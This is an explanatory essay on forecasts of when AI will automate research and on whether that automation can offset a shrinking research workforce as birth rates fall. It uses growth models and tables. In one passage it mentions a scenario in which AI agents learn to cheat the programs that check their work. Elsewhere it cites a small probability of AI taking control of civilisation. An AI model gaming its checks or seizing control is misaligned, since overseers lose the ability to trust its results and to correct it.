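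The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists between October 2025 and February 2026. In its "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and robots can do all the work in autonomous factories. On average, the economists gave a 14% chance that this scenario would best match the world in 2030. Of these forecasts, this is the closest to the automation of all science, but it stops at 2030.

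Even in that scenario, the economists forecast annual TFP growth of only 2% in 2030 and 2.5% in 2050, up from 1% in 2025 (Wladawsky-Berger 2026). That would more than make up for a demographic slowdown, but it is far from an industrial revolution within a few years. The LEAP experts expected larger effects, giving a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did, which is a reasonable stand-in for transformative AI.

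### What the AI companies expect

By April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, according to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025). That October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced goals of building an AI system that works like a research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might fail to meet them.

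In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic describes a business strategy of "closing the loop", in which AI builds better AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is met when the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. In an amended version of the filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The statement is therefore a forecast by people who can see unreleased models, not a report that AI already does the company's research. It gives no date for full automation.

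Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found company leaders only slightly too optimistic, even though optimistic forecasts help them attract investors and staff. Events they expected in six months typically took between six and 18 months.

### How forecasters arrive at these dates

The best-known forecasting method extrapolates METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take an expert around 12 hours. If automating research requires tasks as long as a working year, or about 2,000 hours, the task length would have to double 7.4 more times. It doubled every 210 days historically and every 135 days in 2025, according to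 *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025). AI would therefore reach the required length in mid-2030 at the historical pace and in late 2028 at the 2025 pace. If tasks of a working month were enough, the dates would be spring 2028 and mid-2027.

Nobody knows which task length to choose, and no length may be enough, because research is more than a very long software task. The measurements have also become unreliable. METR's test had too few tasks that were difficult enough for Opus 4.6, and the 95% confidence interval for its result ran from 5 to 66 hours.

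For these reasons, the AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the group assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months until automated coder = D × log2[(U_end − 1) / (U_now − 1)]

D is the doubling time in months. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The formula gives 5 × log2(19), or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. If the current uplift is 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April, the date is September 2027. If it is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as a lower bound, the date is spring 2030.

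The date changes little even though these starting points differ widely. The method's main weakness is its assumption that growth stays exponential until programmers are no longer needed. If the last few tasks are much harder to automate than the rest, an automated coder could arrive many years after the formula's date.

More elaborate models include feedback, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR found that changing one of them, which controls whether task lengths grow faster than exponentially, could shift the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model has eight parameters, which makes its assumptions easier to examine but not necessarily more accurate.

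For their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate of the current speed-up. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since most of the methods rely on the same recent acceleration at Anthropic. That acceleration was also very unlikely under the model, so the matching runs were few and unusual. Lifland and colleagues say they do not yet know why the model was wrong.

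Experts can consider things that no model includes, such as regulation or the difficulty of laboratory work. But they rarely have a record of forecasting events decades away, and their answers depend on exactly what they are asked. An early LEAP survey asked panellists what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios, which is different from asking how likely each scenario is. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after critics pointed out the problem (see the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*).

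### How the forecasts have changed since 2022

The Metaculus median forecast for AGI changed most between mid-2022 and mid-2023, when it moved from mid-2057 to October 2031, The Decoder reported. ChatGPT came out during that period. The median has since stayed between 2031 and 2033. AI researchers also brought forward their date for machines that can do every task, from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one.

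Kokotajlo's group has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. When it published *AI 2027* in April 2025, it considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, although its medians were later. By the end of that year, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder alone was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved that median to mid-2028, and the November update returned to 2027, but for a more demanding event.

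Part of this movement reflects how hard it is to measure AI's effect on research. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress was about 65% as fast as in their AI 2027 scenario, but the speed-up from AI was only 17% of what they had predicted, a gap discussed on the blog Second Thoughts. Nine months later, the group judged that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

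Near-term forecasts have mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert expected AI to solve 33% of the problems in a hard programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and AI helped to solve one in 2026. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most.

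This record is a reason to expect general AI earlier than the LEAP median, particularly as the panel answered before the mathematical results and METR's report. The panel's long tail of later dates still deserves weight, because the forecasts that proved too slow were mostly about software, mathematics and benchmarks, where AI learns fastest. Errors in those forecasts over 18 months are weak evidence about when machines will run most of the world's laboratories.

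### The case for longer timelines

The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's evidence but questions its implications. People with long timelines mostly doubt the step from an excellent AI researcher to a system that can do every expert's work, because that step may require data from fields where experiments are slow. METR's report contains no evidence about this step, so it gives these sceptics little reason to change their minds.

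Tadepalli also suspects that some of the acceleration came from growth in the computing power available for experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, a separate use of the same chips. If Tadepalli is right, progress depends on buying ever more chips as well as on AI improving itself, and will slow when companies can no longer increase their spending so quickly.

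That would stretch out the later part of the forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's model, computing power and the number of human researchers grow more slowly in later years, so if AI has not automated research by the early 2030s, each further year will bring less progress than a year does now. Even in August 2026, after the group had shortened its timelines, Halstead gave a 20% chance that an automated coder would not exist by January 2035.

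Current methods may also reach a limit. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that in a March 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In the "Plateau" scenario of the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, developers run short of training data and AI agents learn to cheat the programs that check their work. Models in the scenario still fail at basic reasoning in 2026, which did not happen. But cheating the checks would be a greater problem in fields where nobody can verify a result quickly.

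These arguments give much more reason to expect a delay in automating all of science than in automating AI research. The evidence for automated AI research within the next decade is strong, even if 2027 proves too early. Forecasts that all of science will be automated soon also assume that very capable AI would quickly overcome the shortage of data, robots and laboratory time. That may be true, since such an AI could design better robots and choose better experiments, but nobody has tested it. All of science could plausibly be automated well before 2050 or only after 2100.

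### Comparison with children born in 2027

A child born in 2027 would start a research career in about 2055. Based on the LEAP experts' figures, AI has a little under a 50% chance of outperforming most professionals at desk work by then. The table compares the central dates with 2055. A row has no remaining probability if the forecasters did not state one that far ahead.

| Forecast | Event | Central date | Compared with 2055 | Probability remaining |
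|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 28 years earlier | – |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | Around the start of 2028 | 27 years earlier | – |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | AGI, including some physical skills | 2031 | 24 years earlier | – |
| METR, February 2026 | 99% of AI research automated | About 2032 | 23 years earlier | – |
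| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 | 8 years earlier | Just under 50% after 2050 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI for non-physical work | About 2057 | 2 years later | 60% after 2050, 20% after 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better at every occupation | 2116 | 61 years later | More than 50% after 2100 |

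## How much research must AI take over to make up for missing researchers?

Suppose the number of researchers shrinks by 1% a year, roughly the long-run pace at a fertility rate of 1.5. If AI takes over half of all research tasks, the remaining researchers could keep research effort at or above its old level for about 69 years. Keeping innovation at its old pace is harder because research effort has to keep growing. AI might have to do about 70% of research tasks after 25 years and more than 90% after 50. Neither goal requires full automation, but the second requires AI to keep taking over tasks without a long pause.

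### When no task can replace another

Assume that research consists of many tasks, that all of them are necessary, and that extra work on one cannot make up for neglecting another. A drug project with brilliant chemistry and no safety tests does not produce a drug. If AI does a fraction θ (theta) of the tasks at negligible cost, the researchers who used to do them can move to the rest. The same people then have only 1 − θ of the old work to cover, so

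research effort per researcher rises by a factor of 1/(1 − θ)

If AI does half the tasks, each researcher achieves twice as much, which offsets 69 years of decline in a workforce that shrinks by 1% a year. If AI does nine tenths, each researcher achieves ten times as much, which offsets about 230 years of decline. Even saving each scientist five hours in a 40-hour week offsets about 13 years.

Even if research effort stayed constant, TFP growth would halve in 33 years. Keeping it at 1.25% a year requires research effort to grow by 4% a year. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, effort per researcher has to rise by about 5% a year, so the share of tasks that people still do must shrink by about 5% a year.

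| Years since the decline began | Share of tasks AI must do to keep effort level | Share AI must do to keep effort growing by 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 39% |
| 25 | 22% | 71% |
| 50 | 39% | 91% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Past automation was fast enough for the lower target but not for the higher one. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so the share left to people shrank by about 1.7% a year. These figures cover the whole private sector rather than research, and they are rough because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to identify which tasks firms had automated. The comparison may also understate how much automation is needed, because human research effort grew by about 4% a year while computers were already taking over calculation and other research tasks. AI would therefore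 have to add to that earlier automation rather than just continue it.

The formula also assumes that researchers can move to the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that GDP would rise by only 18% if AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, while everything else stayed the same. A gain of that size in research would offset about 17 years of decline, compared with 40 years if the people AI replaced moved to the other tasks. A statistician can't easily become a surgeon, but over several decades most of the workforce turns over, and students can train for the work that AI still does badly.

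### When machines can partly replace people

In many projects, more of one input can make up for less of another. A chemist with a powerful simulator may need fewer colleagues in the laboratory. Economists often describe this with the formula

S = M^θ × N^(1−θ)

where M is the input from machines, including AI, and N is the number of researchers. In this version, θ is again the fraction of tasks that machines do. The growth rates then add up in proportion:

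growth of S = θ × growth of M + (1 − θ) × growth of N

With θ at 0.5 and a workforce shrinking by 1% a year, machine input has to grow by 1% a year to keep research effort constant, and by 9% a year to keep it growing at 4%. If the machines' share is smaller, their input has to grow faster.

| Share of tasks machines do | Machine growth needed to keep effort level | Machine growth needed for 4% growth in effort |
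|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% a year | 49% a year |
| 25% | 3% a year | 19% a year |
| 50% | 1% a year | 9% a year |
| 90% | 0.1% a year | 4.6% a year |

If laboratories spend efficiently, θ equals the machines' share of research spending. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* puts that share at between 3% and 20% in US science and engineering fields, which would place most research today near the top of the table. The paper also found that research using deep learning, the method behind modern AI, relies on capital about five times as heavily as other research does. θ should therefore rise as AI spreads through research.

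In the paper's growth model, the spread of deep learning would make US productivity grow two to three times as fast as the 0.8% a year of the previous decade. But long-run growth in that model is a multiple of population growth. AI makes the multiple larger, but if the population stops growing, long-run growth still falls to zero.

The reason is that research budgets depend on output. If TFP grows by 1.25% a year and firms invest in line with it, output per person grows by about 1.9%. With a population shrinking by 1% a year, total output grows by only 0.9%, and so does a research budget that stays a constant share of it. To get from 0.9% to the required 9%, research would need a rising share of output, or machines that improve much faster than other goods. Computers have improved that way for decades, but buildings, chemicals and particle accelerators have no equivalent of Moore's law, which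 Chad Jones cited in his San Francisco Fed talk and under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, or grows by about 41% a year.

### Which description fits research better?

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero if no task can replace another, and one in the formula with M and N. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Ben Jones, 2025) reports an earlier estimate by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor of about one half in the median field, across hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Their study looked at how people combine in teams, so it is only indirect evidence about how people and machines combine.

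Ben Jones also notes that his computer takes a minute to run a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as much. If machine calculation could easily substitute for the other research tasks, this speedup should have transformed economics.

With an elasticity of one half, automation helps more than the 1/(1 − θ) formula implies. When AI takes over half the tasks, half as many tasks limit research, and each has twice as many people working on it. Research effort per researcher rises by a factor of 1/(1 − θ)², which is four in this case and enough to offset almost 140 years of 1% annual decline in the number of researchers. For effort to keep growing by 4% a year, the share of tasks left to people would have to shrink by about 2.5% a year, half the pace in the stricter case. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3, which would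 put the answer in between.

Ben Jones calculates how much AI could speed up research if it were infinitely good at the tasks it took over. The limit is fourfold if AI took over a quarter of the tasks people do now, and 225-fold if it took over 90%. These limits assume a fixed budget, so a laboratory that spends less on machines can hire more people. That may not be possible when the workforce is shrinking. If the number of researchers can't rise, the same equations give limits of about 2.7-fold and 150-fold.

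Better tools alone would speed up research much less. In Ben Jones's model, if AI became infinitely good at half the tasks that research machines already do, but took over none from people, research would speed up by 44%. Without extra hiring, the gain would fall to 20%, enough to make up for about 18 years of decline.

### If some tasks always need people

The main reason to doubt that AI can make up for missing researchers indefinitely is that some essential tasks may stay with people. Aghion, Jones and Jones studied this possibility in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, using the model that Ben Jones presented at the GovAI seminar. They call essential tasks that are hard to improve "bottlenecks".

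If AI takes over a batch of research tasks and automation then stops, the effect on growth depends on the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is below one, technology rises to a higher path, but its long-run growth again follows the number of researchers. If it is exactly one, growth is permanently faster because society can keep adding machines. If it is above one, research no longer needs people, and growth can explode even without further automation. Aghion and colleagues consider an elasticity below one the natural case.

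The idea production function shows how long a one-time gain would last. Suppose AI takes over nine tenths of research tasks at once and no more after that, while the number of researchers falls by 1% a year. With the 1/(1 − θ) formula, TFP growth jumps from 1.25% to 7% a year but falls back to 1.25% after 24 years. Research effort is then still almost eight times its level before AI, but rapid progress has used up the easier ideas. TFP levels off at 3.7 times its initial level, compared with 1.96 times without AI. If AI takes over only half the tasks, the boost to growth lasts 11 years and TFP levels off at 2.3 times its initial level.

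The gain is still large. TFP nearly doubles in those 24 years, about as much as the shrinking workforce could achieve without AI in its entire future. Society would also have that time to raise fertility or automate the remaining tasks.

Aghion and colleagues show that if AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, even a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth, because they concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. AI never has to automate every task, but it has to keep automating more of them. US history fits this result. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the private sector's later TFP growth would have disappeared, even though existing machines would have kept improving. With a lower elasticity, the figure is 57%.

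New work for people could slow AI's takeover of research. Aghion and colleagues discuss a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which new tasks may appear as quickly as machines take over old ones. Mathematicians, for example, already have the new task of working out what a 17-million-line proof means. If such tasks keep appearing, the share of research that AI does could stop rising even while AI improves.

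It may take a long time to find out whether some tasks will always need people. Jones and Tonetti simulated one economy in which machines eventually do everything and another in which 3% of tasks always need people. With automation continuing at its historical pace, the two economies followed almost the same path for 75 years, with growth rising to about 2.5% a year by 2075. Growth then exploded in the first economy and sank towards 0.5% in the second. A few decades of good results from AI would therefore not prove that the demographic problem had gone away. The simulations also assume that the population grows by 1% a year. If it shrank by 1% instead, output and research budgets would grow roughly two percentage points a year more slowly, and the acceleration would be weaker.

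### The case for explosive growth

If AI can do everything that people do, the number of people no longer limits research. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the arguments that growth would then become explosive, which it defines as world output growing by more than 30% a year. One of the main arguments rests on the feedback between output, machines and technology that Ben Jones described at the GovAI seminar.

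Ideas still get harder to find in their account, so the feedback has to be strong enough to overcome that. Growth explodes if

λ/β + share of production that society can expand by investing > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.32 for λ/β. If AI and machines do all the work, the second term is about 1 and the sum is well above the threshold. If AI automates research but people still do most other work, the second term is closer to a third, capital's usual share, and the sum is only about 0.65. Trammell and Korinek take a similar view in a review of the economic literature, where they say that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it.

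Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that AI workers could multiply quickly enough without any new technology. At the prices they used, hardware with the computing power of a human brain costs about $15,000. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could grow explosively just by adding AI workers. They give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

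*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts that AI will produce a century of technological progress in a decade. AI research effort is growing much faster than human research effort, so once the two are similar in size, total effort will grow almost as fast as AI effort.

Such an explosion requires far more automation than replacing missing researchers does. Fitting a century of TFP growth at 1.25% a year into ten years would require research effort to jump immediately to about 21 times its present level and to reach almost 1,200 times its present level by the end of the decade. By the 1/(1 − θ) formula, people would then be doing about one research task in 1,200. Over the same decade, AI could offset a 1% yearly decline in researchers and keep TFP growing at its old pace while people still did 61% of the tasks. Many reasons to doubt an explosion are therefore not reasons to doubt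 that AI can replace the missing researchers.

Economists disagree about how much bottlenecks would delay an explosion in growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research that improve each other. In their simulation, full automation of software research and just 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. The equations no longer describe a real economy at that point, but growth would be extremely fast before then. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest case, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, but growth still doesn't explode until about 2060.

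Much of the disagreement is about how quickly AI will take over tasks outside software. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough, whereas Jones and Tonetti infer the speed of automation from the past. Recent progress in AI supports a faster pace for software research, but it is much weaker evidence for a faster pace in laboratories and factories.

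### Could more automation slow the growth of knowledge?

Additional research effort produces less if it goes into minor improvements. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models innovation as the combination of existing ideas. A firm can combine ideas from neighbouring fields, which is easy but leads to small advances, or from distant fields, which fails more often but leads to larger ones. A successful firm earns monopoly profits until a competitor's innovation replaces its own.

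AI makes all combinations easier, especially distant ones, so at first firms become more ambitious. But AI also helps their competitors, so innovations arrive more often and each monopoly ends sooner. A radical innovation also opens up new research opportunities, which attract more competitors. Past some level of automation, the shorter monopoly can outweigh the benefit of AI, and firms return to small, safe innovations.

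Firms' retreat from distant ideas does not always slow the growth of knowledge, because many small steps can add up to more than a few large ones. As automation increases, knowledge growth can keep rising, or it can rise and then fall if firms become cautious quickly enough. The retreat depends on the assumption that radical innovations create more opportunities for competitors than minor ones do. Without that assumption, more automation always leads firms to combine more distant ideas.

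Aghion and colleagues also warn that AI could discourage firms from paying for human research by making it easier to take over a competitor's market. If innovation still needs some of that research, growth could slow or even end.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI narrows the range of research topics. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study by Hao and colleagues, which found that natural scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics shrank by almost 5%. They also cite Hill and Stein, who found that AlphaFold2 drew researchers towards proteins whose structures had been unknown. If the range of topics narrows, counting papers or tasks would overstate how well AI can replace missing researchers. But patents and profits mainly influence companies, so governments could counter this narrowing by funding more ambitious research at universities.

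### Experiments, equipment and regulation

Some limits on research would remain no matter how many people or AI systems worked on it. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives an example in which reading the literature and generating hypotheses take up 5% of a project's time. Making both 100 times faster would shorten the project by less than 5%, because experiments and peer review would take as long as before.

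Such delays limit an explosion more than they limit the replacement of missing researchers. If ten teams each run a ten-year study and start a year apart, one study finishes every year. If half of the staff were missing and AI did their work, results would keep coming at that rate, and the missing researchers would also have had to wait ten years for each study. Waiting is a greater obstacle to acceleration, particularly when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this applies to AI research itself, because a thousand copies of an AI researcher cannot work on steps simultaneously if each step has to follow the last.

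Equipment also limits the replacement of missing researchers less than it limits the acceleration of research. Existing telescopes and particle accelerators remain when the number of researchers falls, and each remaining scientist can have more time on them. But instruments wear out, and a smaller economy may not be able to afford the next generation of very expensive ones. Clinical trials depend more directly on population because they need patients. A country with half as many people has roughly half as many patients with any given rare disease, and AI cannot take their place in a trial.

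Regulatory approval can delay the use of a discovery after the research is finished. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on it almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly because the agency has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. A month's delay makes little difference to innovation over half a century, but if AI produced ten times as many promising drugs, regulators with the same staff and procedures would fall far behind.

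Governments could also restrict AI. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this one of the most credible reasons why growth might not explode, but they doubt that restrictions would last, since countries would have to coordinate worldwide and resist strong incentives to use AI. Narrower rules could require people to do particular tasks, such as approving a trial on human patients. These tasks would limit research only if too few qualified people could do them, and a larger share of the shrinking research workforce could move to them as AI took over the rest.

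## Is depopulation a threat to innovation only if AI research automation stalls?

Depopulation is a threat to innovation mainly, but not only, if AI research automation stalls. If AI takes over nearly all research within a few decades, having fewer human researchers will reduce innovation only slightly. But the slowdown will do some harm before then, and people may have to keep doing some essential tasks long after AI does the rest.

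### The argument

People who think AI makes the demographic slowdown unimportant rely on three premises:

1. Falling birth rates take decades to slow innovation.
2. AI will probably automate research before that happens.
3. Once AI has automated research, innovation no longer depends on the number of human researchers.

It follows that depopulation threatens innovation only if research automation stalls, arriving decades late or not at all.

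Innovation starts to slow as soon as researcher growth slows, which has already happened in rich countries. The research workforce itself will probably peak between 2050 and 2070, since falling birth rates take decades to shrink it. How far technology falls behind depends on how long the world has to wait for AI to take over research. The table uses the idea production function with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. Technology starts out growing by 1.25% a year, and researcher growth drops immediately from 4% a year to either 2% or zero. The entries show how far technology has fallen behind its old path by the time AI takes over, measured by how long the missing progress would have taken at the old pace.

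| Wait until AI automates research | Progress lost if researchers grow by 2% a year | Progress lost if their number stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 months | 4 months |
| 10 years | 8 months | 15 months |
| 25 years | 3.4 years | 6.3 years |
| 50 years | 11 years | 19 years |

If AI automates research within ten years, the loss is hard to notice. If automation takes 25 years, the loss is still modest. With 2% researcher growth, TFP is about 4% lower than it would otherwise have been, and with no growth it is about 8% lower. AI could also recover the lost progress quickly. If technology then advanced ten times as fast as before, 3.4 years' worth of progress would take about four months. But people who died waiting for a treatment would not benefit.

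AI is less certain to come first. The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 60% chance of AGI by 2065, when the number of researchers will probably be near its peak, and forecasters with shorter timelines give a much higher chance. But even if AI arrives after the peak, in 2080 for example, it can still end a slowdown that began earlier. Depopulation prevents this only if innovation slows so much that AI comes centuries late or never, which is the outcome Hanson's deadline is based on.

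The last premise holds if AI can do every research task. If people still have to do some of them, the number of people can limit innovation.

### MacAskill and Lifland on stagnation

The philosopher William MacAskill, who later co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published a book on humanity's long-term future in 2022. In What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, he gave probabilities for four paths the world could take by 2100:

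| Path | Probability |
|---|---|
| Growth slows, tending towards stagnation | 35% |
| Growth speeds up, perhaps because of AI | 30% |
| Growth continues at 2–4% a year | 25% |
| A catastrophe kills billions of people | 10% |

He separately put the chance that AI takes control of civilisation this century at around 3%. He warned that all these numbers were very uncertain and that he would probably disagree with several of them by the time the book came out.

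Eli Lifland, who now forecasts AI timelines at the AI Futures Project, thought MacAskill's 35% chance of stagnation was far too high. He added MacAskill's 30% for faster growth to the 3% for an AI takeover, and interpreted the sum as a 33% chance of transformative AI by 2100. The 35% for stagnation falls within the remaining 67%, so MacAskill's numbers imply about a 52% chance of stagnation if transformative AI does not arrive by then.

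Lifland gave transformative AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe. He thought a world with transformative AI would not stagnate, so the probability of stagnation could be at most 20%. He put it at 5% overall and 25% if transformative AI does not arrive. He and four other forecasters gave estimates ranging from 1% to 10%, with a combined estimate of 5%.

The two men therefore disagreed both about AI and about what would happen without it. Multiplying the chance of no transformative AI by the chance of stagnation in that case shows how much each disagreement matters:

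| | MacAskill's 52% chance of stagnation without transformative AI | Lifland's 25% |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's 33% chance of transformative AI | 35% | 17% |
| Lifland's 80% | 10% | 5% |

Most of the gap between MacAskill's and Lifland's estimates comes from their AI timelines. Someone who shared MacAskill's pessimism about a world without transformative AI but had Lifland's timelines would put the chance of stagnation at only about 10%.

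None of these figures is the probability of a demographic slowdown. MacAskill described stagnation in terms of total output, which grows more slowly when the population shrinks, even if each worker's productivity rises as fast as before. Growth could also slow for reasons unrelated to fertility.

Lifland expected less stagnation even without transformative AI. One of his two main reasons was that he thought some countries would turn to human cloning or genetic enhancement, which taboos now hold back, if growth began to falter. This would be a slow remedy, because a cloned or genetically enhanced child born in 2050 would not start a research career until the late 2070s.

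Lifland also doubted that research productivity has fallen as far as MacAskill believed. According to MacAskill, research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800 while productivity growth has stayed level or declined slightly, so the same effort now produces at most a five-hundredth as much growth. Lifland accepted the increase in effort but thought that true productivity growth might have risen between fivefold and fiftyfold, in which case research productivity would have fallen by a factor of 10 to 100. Official statistics barely count free services such as search engines, and recent research may not have shown up in GDP yet. New fields such as deep learning also offer new easy discoveries.

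Even so, ideas would be getting much harder to find, and the correction requires very large measurement errors. If productivity grew by 0.5% a year in 1800, a fivefold increase in the growth rate would bring it to 2.5% today, twice the 1.25% starting rate used above. A fiftyfold increase would bring it to 25%, which is hard to believe.

The two also disagreed about how long stagnation would last. MacAskill pointed out that even a small chance of very long stagnation greatly raises the expected length. With a 90% chance of 200 years and a 10% chance of 10,000 years, the expected length is 1,180 years. Lifland's estimate was 600 years. He argued that if the world keeps some variety of cultures, those with high fertility will eventually make up most of the population.

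Dean Spears, co-author with Michael Geruso of *With a Whimper*, disputes this kind of argument in Clearer Thinking's *How much does global population decline matter?* (2025). For a high-fertility group to take over, each generation of its children would have to stay in the group and have large families. The French Catholics of Quebec once had some of the highest birth rates anywhere, but their fertility fell and many of their descendants left the Church. Geruso and Spears also cite simulations in which a small group with consistently very high fertility takes around seven centuries to have a major effect on world population. Even if Lifland is right about the mechanism, it would probably be too slow to shorten stagnation much below his 600 years.

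MacAskill has since moved towards shorter timelines. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He had previously given more weight to long-run trends, which make any sudden change look unlikely. He changed his approach after an informal comparison found that people who reasoned in detail about how something worked had forecast COVID-19, solar power and AI better than those who relied on such trends. He acknowledged that superforecasters did not share many of his new views. His 35% estimate for stagnation predates this change, so it is a poor guide to his current view.

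### What could cause a stall lasting decades?

AI research automation could stall at a technical plateau if current methods never produce AI that can judge open-ended research or run a laboratory. The plateau could last a long time, because nobody can predict when the missing idea will be found. AI funding collapsed in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, and each time it took up to about a decade to recover. The field is now far larger and has AI to help it, so a plateau of several decades in software research seems unlikely. A plateau that long seems more likely in the physical sciences, where experiments are slow and training data are scarce. The most plausible stall is therefore a partial one, in which AI develops better AI while people still run most of the world's laboratories.

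If AI research automation plateaued, researchers would still have the existing AI, and whatever time it saves them would offset some years of decline in their number. But the time saved would stop growing, while the decline could continue for centuries.

**Limits on money, chips and power.** MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that AI is now growing from a tiny part of the economy into a large one, which can happen only once. He argued from this that progress will be unusually fast over the next five to ten years. His point also implies that progress will slow afterwards if AI has not automated research by then.

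Suppose AI development takes up 1% of world output, and spending on it grows by 50% a year while the economy grows by 3%. In about six years, AI development will take up 10% of output. If its share cannot rise further, spending can then grow only as fast as the economy, and a tenfold increase in spending will take 78 years instead of less than six.

Chips and software would keep improving, so progress would slow rather than stop. Temporary shortages of chips or electricity are less serious, because companies can build new factories and power plants within about a decade.

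Companies or governments could stop AI development because they think it is too dangerous. Lifland and his colleagues now call for an industry-wide pause for this reason.

Holding back a finished model is a much smaller step. Hospitals and universities would have to wait for it, but the company could still use it for its own research.

A delay of a few years in the arrival of AI makes little difference to how much demographic change slows innovation. If researcher growth has fallen to 2% a year, waiting 12 years for AI instead of ten means losing about three more months of progress. Waiting 50 years instead of ten means losing about ten more years, and by then the research workforce may have started to shrink.

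To last that long, a halt would have to survive many changes of government in every country able to train advanced AI. It would also become easier to break as training became cheaper. If the cost of training a given model halved every two years, a model that costs $10 billion today would cost about $10 million in 20 years. Governments could slow this fall in cost by restricting chip production, but they would have to keep those restrictions in place too.

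Some restrictions do last. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, yet 30 years later nobody has credibly reported cloning a person. But AI offers governments and companies far more money and military power than cloning people does. If a halt caused stagnation, the pressure to end the halt would grow, just as Lifland expected stagnation to break the taboo on cloning. The pressure might build slowly, though, because a demographic slowdown is too gradual for most voters to notice.

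Slowing AI down does not have to stall it. MacAskill recommends slowing an intelligence explosion, in which AI abilities and technology would advance extremely fast. But he thinks economic growth of about 10% a year would be good, which is several times the recent world rate.

A war between great powers could stall AI research automation by destroying chip factories and data centres. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so even a regional war could set AI back by years. A delay of decades would probably require much wider destruction. In What We Owe The Future, MacAskill put the chance of a catastrophe that returns the world to pre-industrial technology this century at around 1%, and the chance of recovering from one at 95% or more. He lowered the chance of recovery to below 90% if people have already used up the easily accessible fossil fuels.

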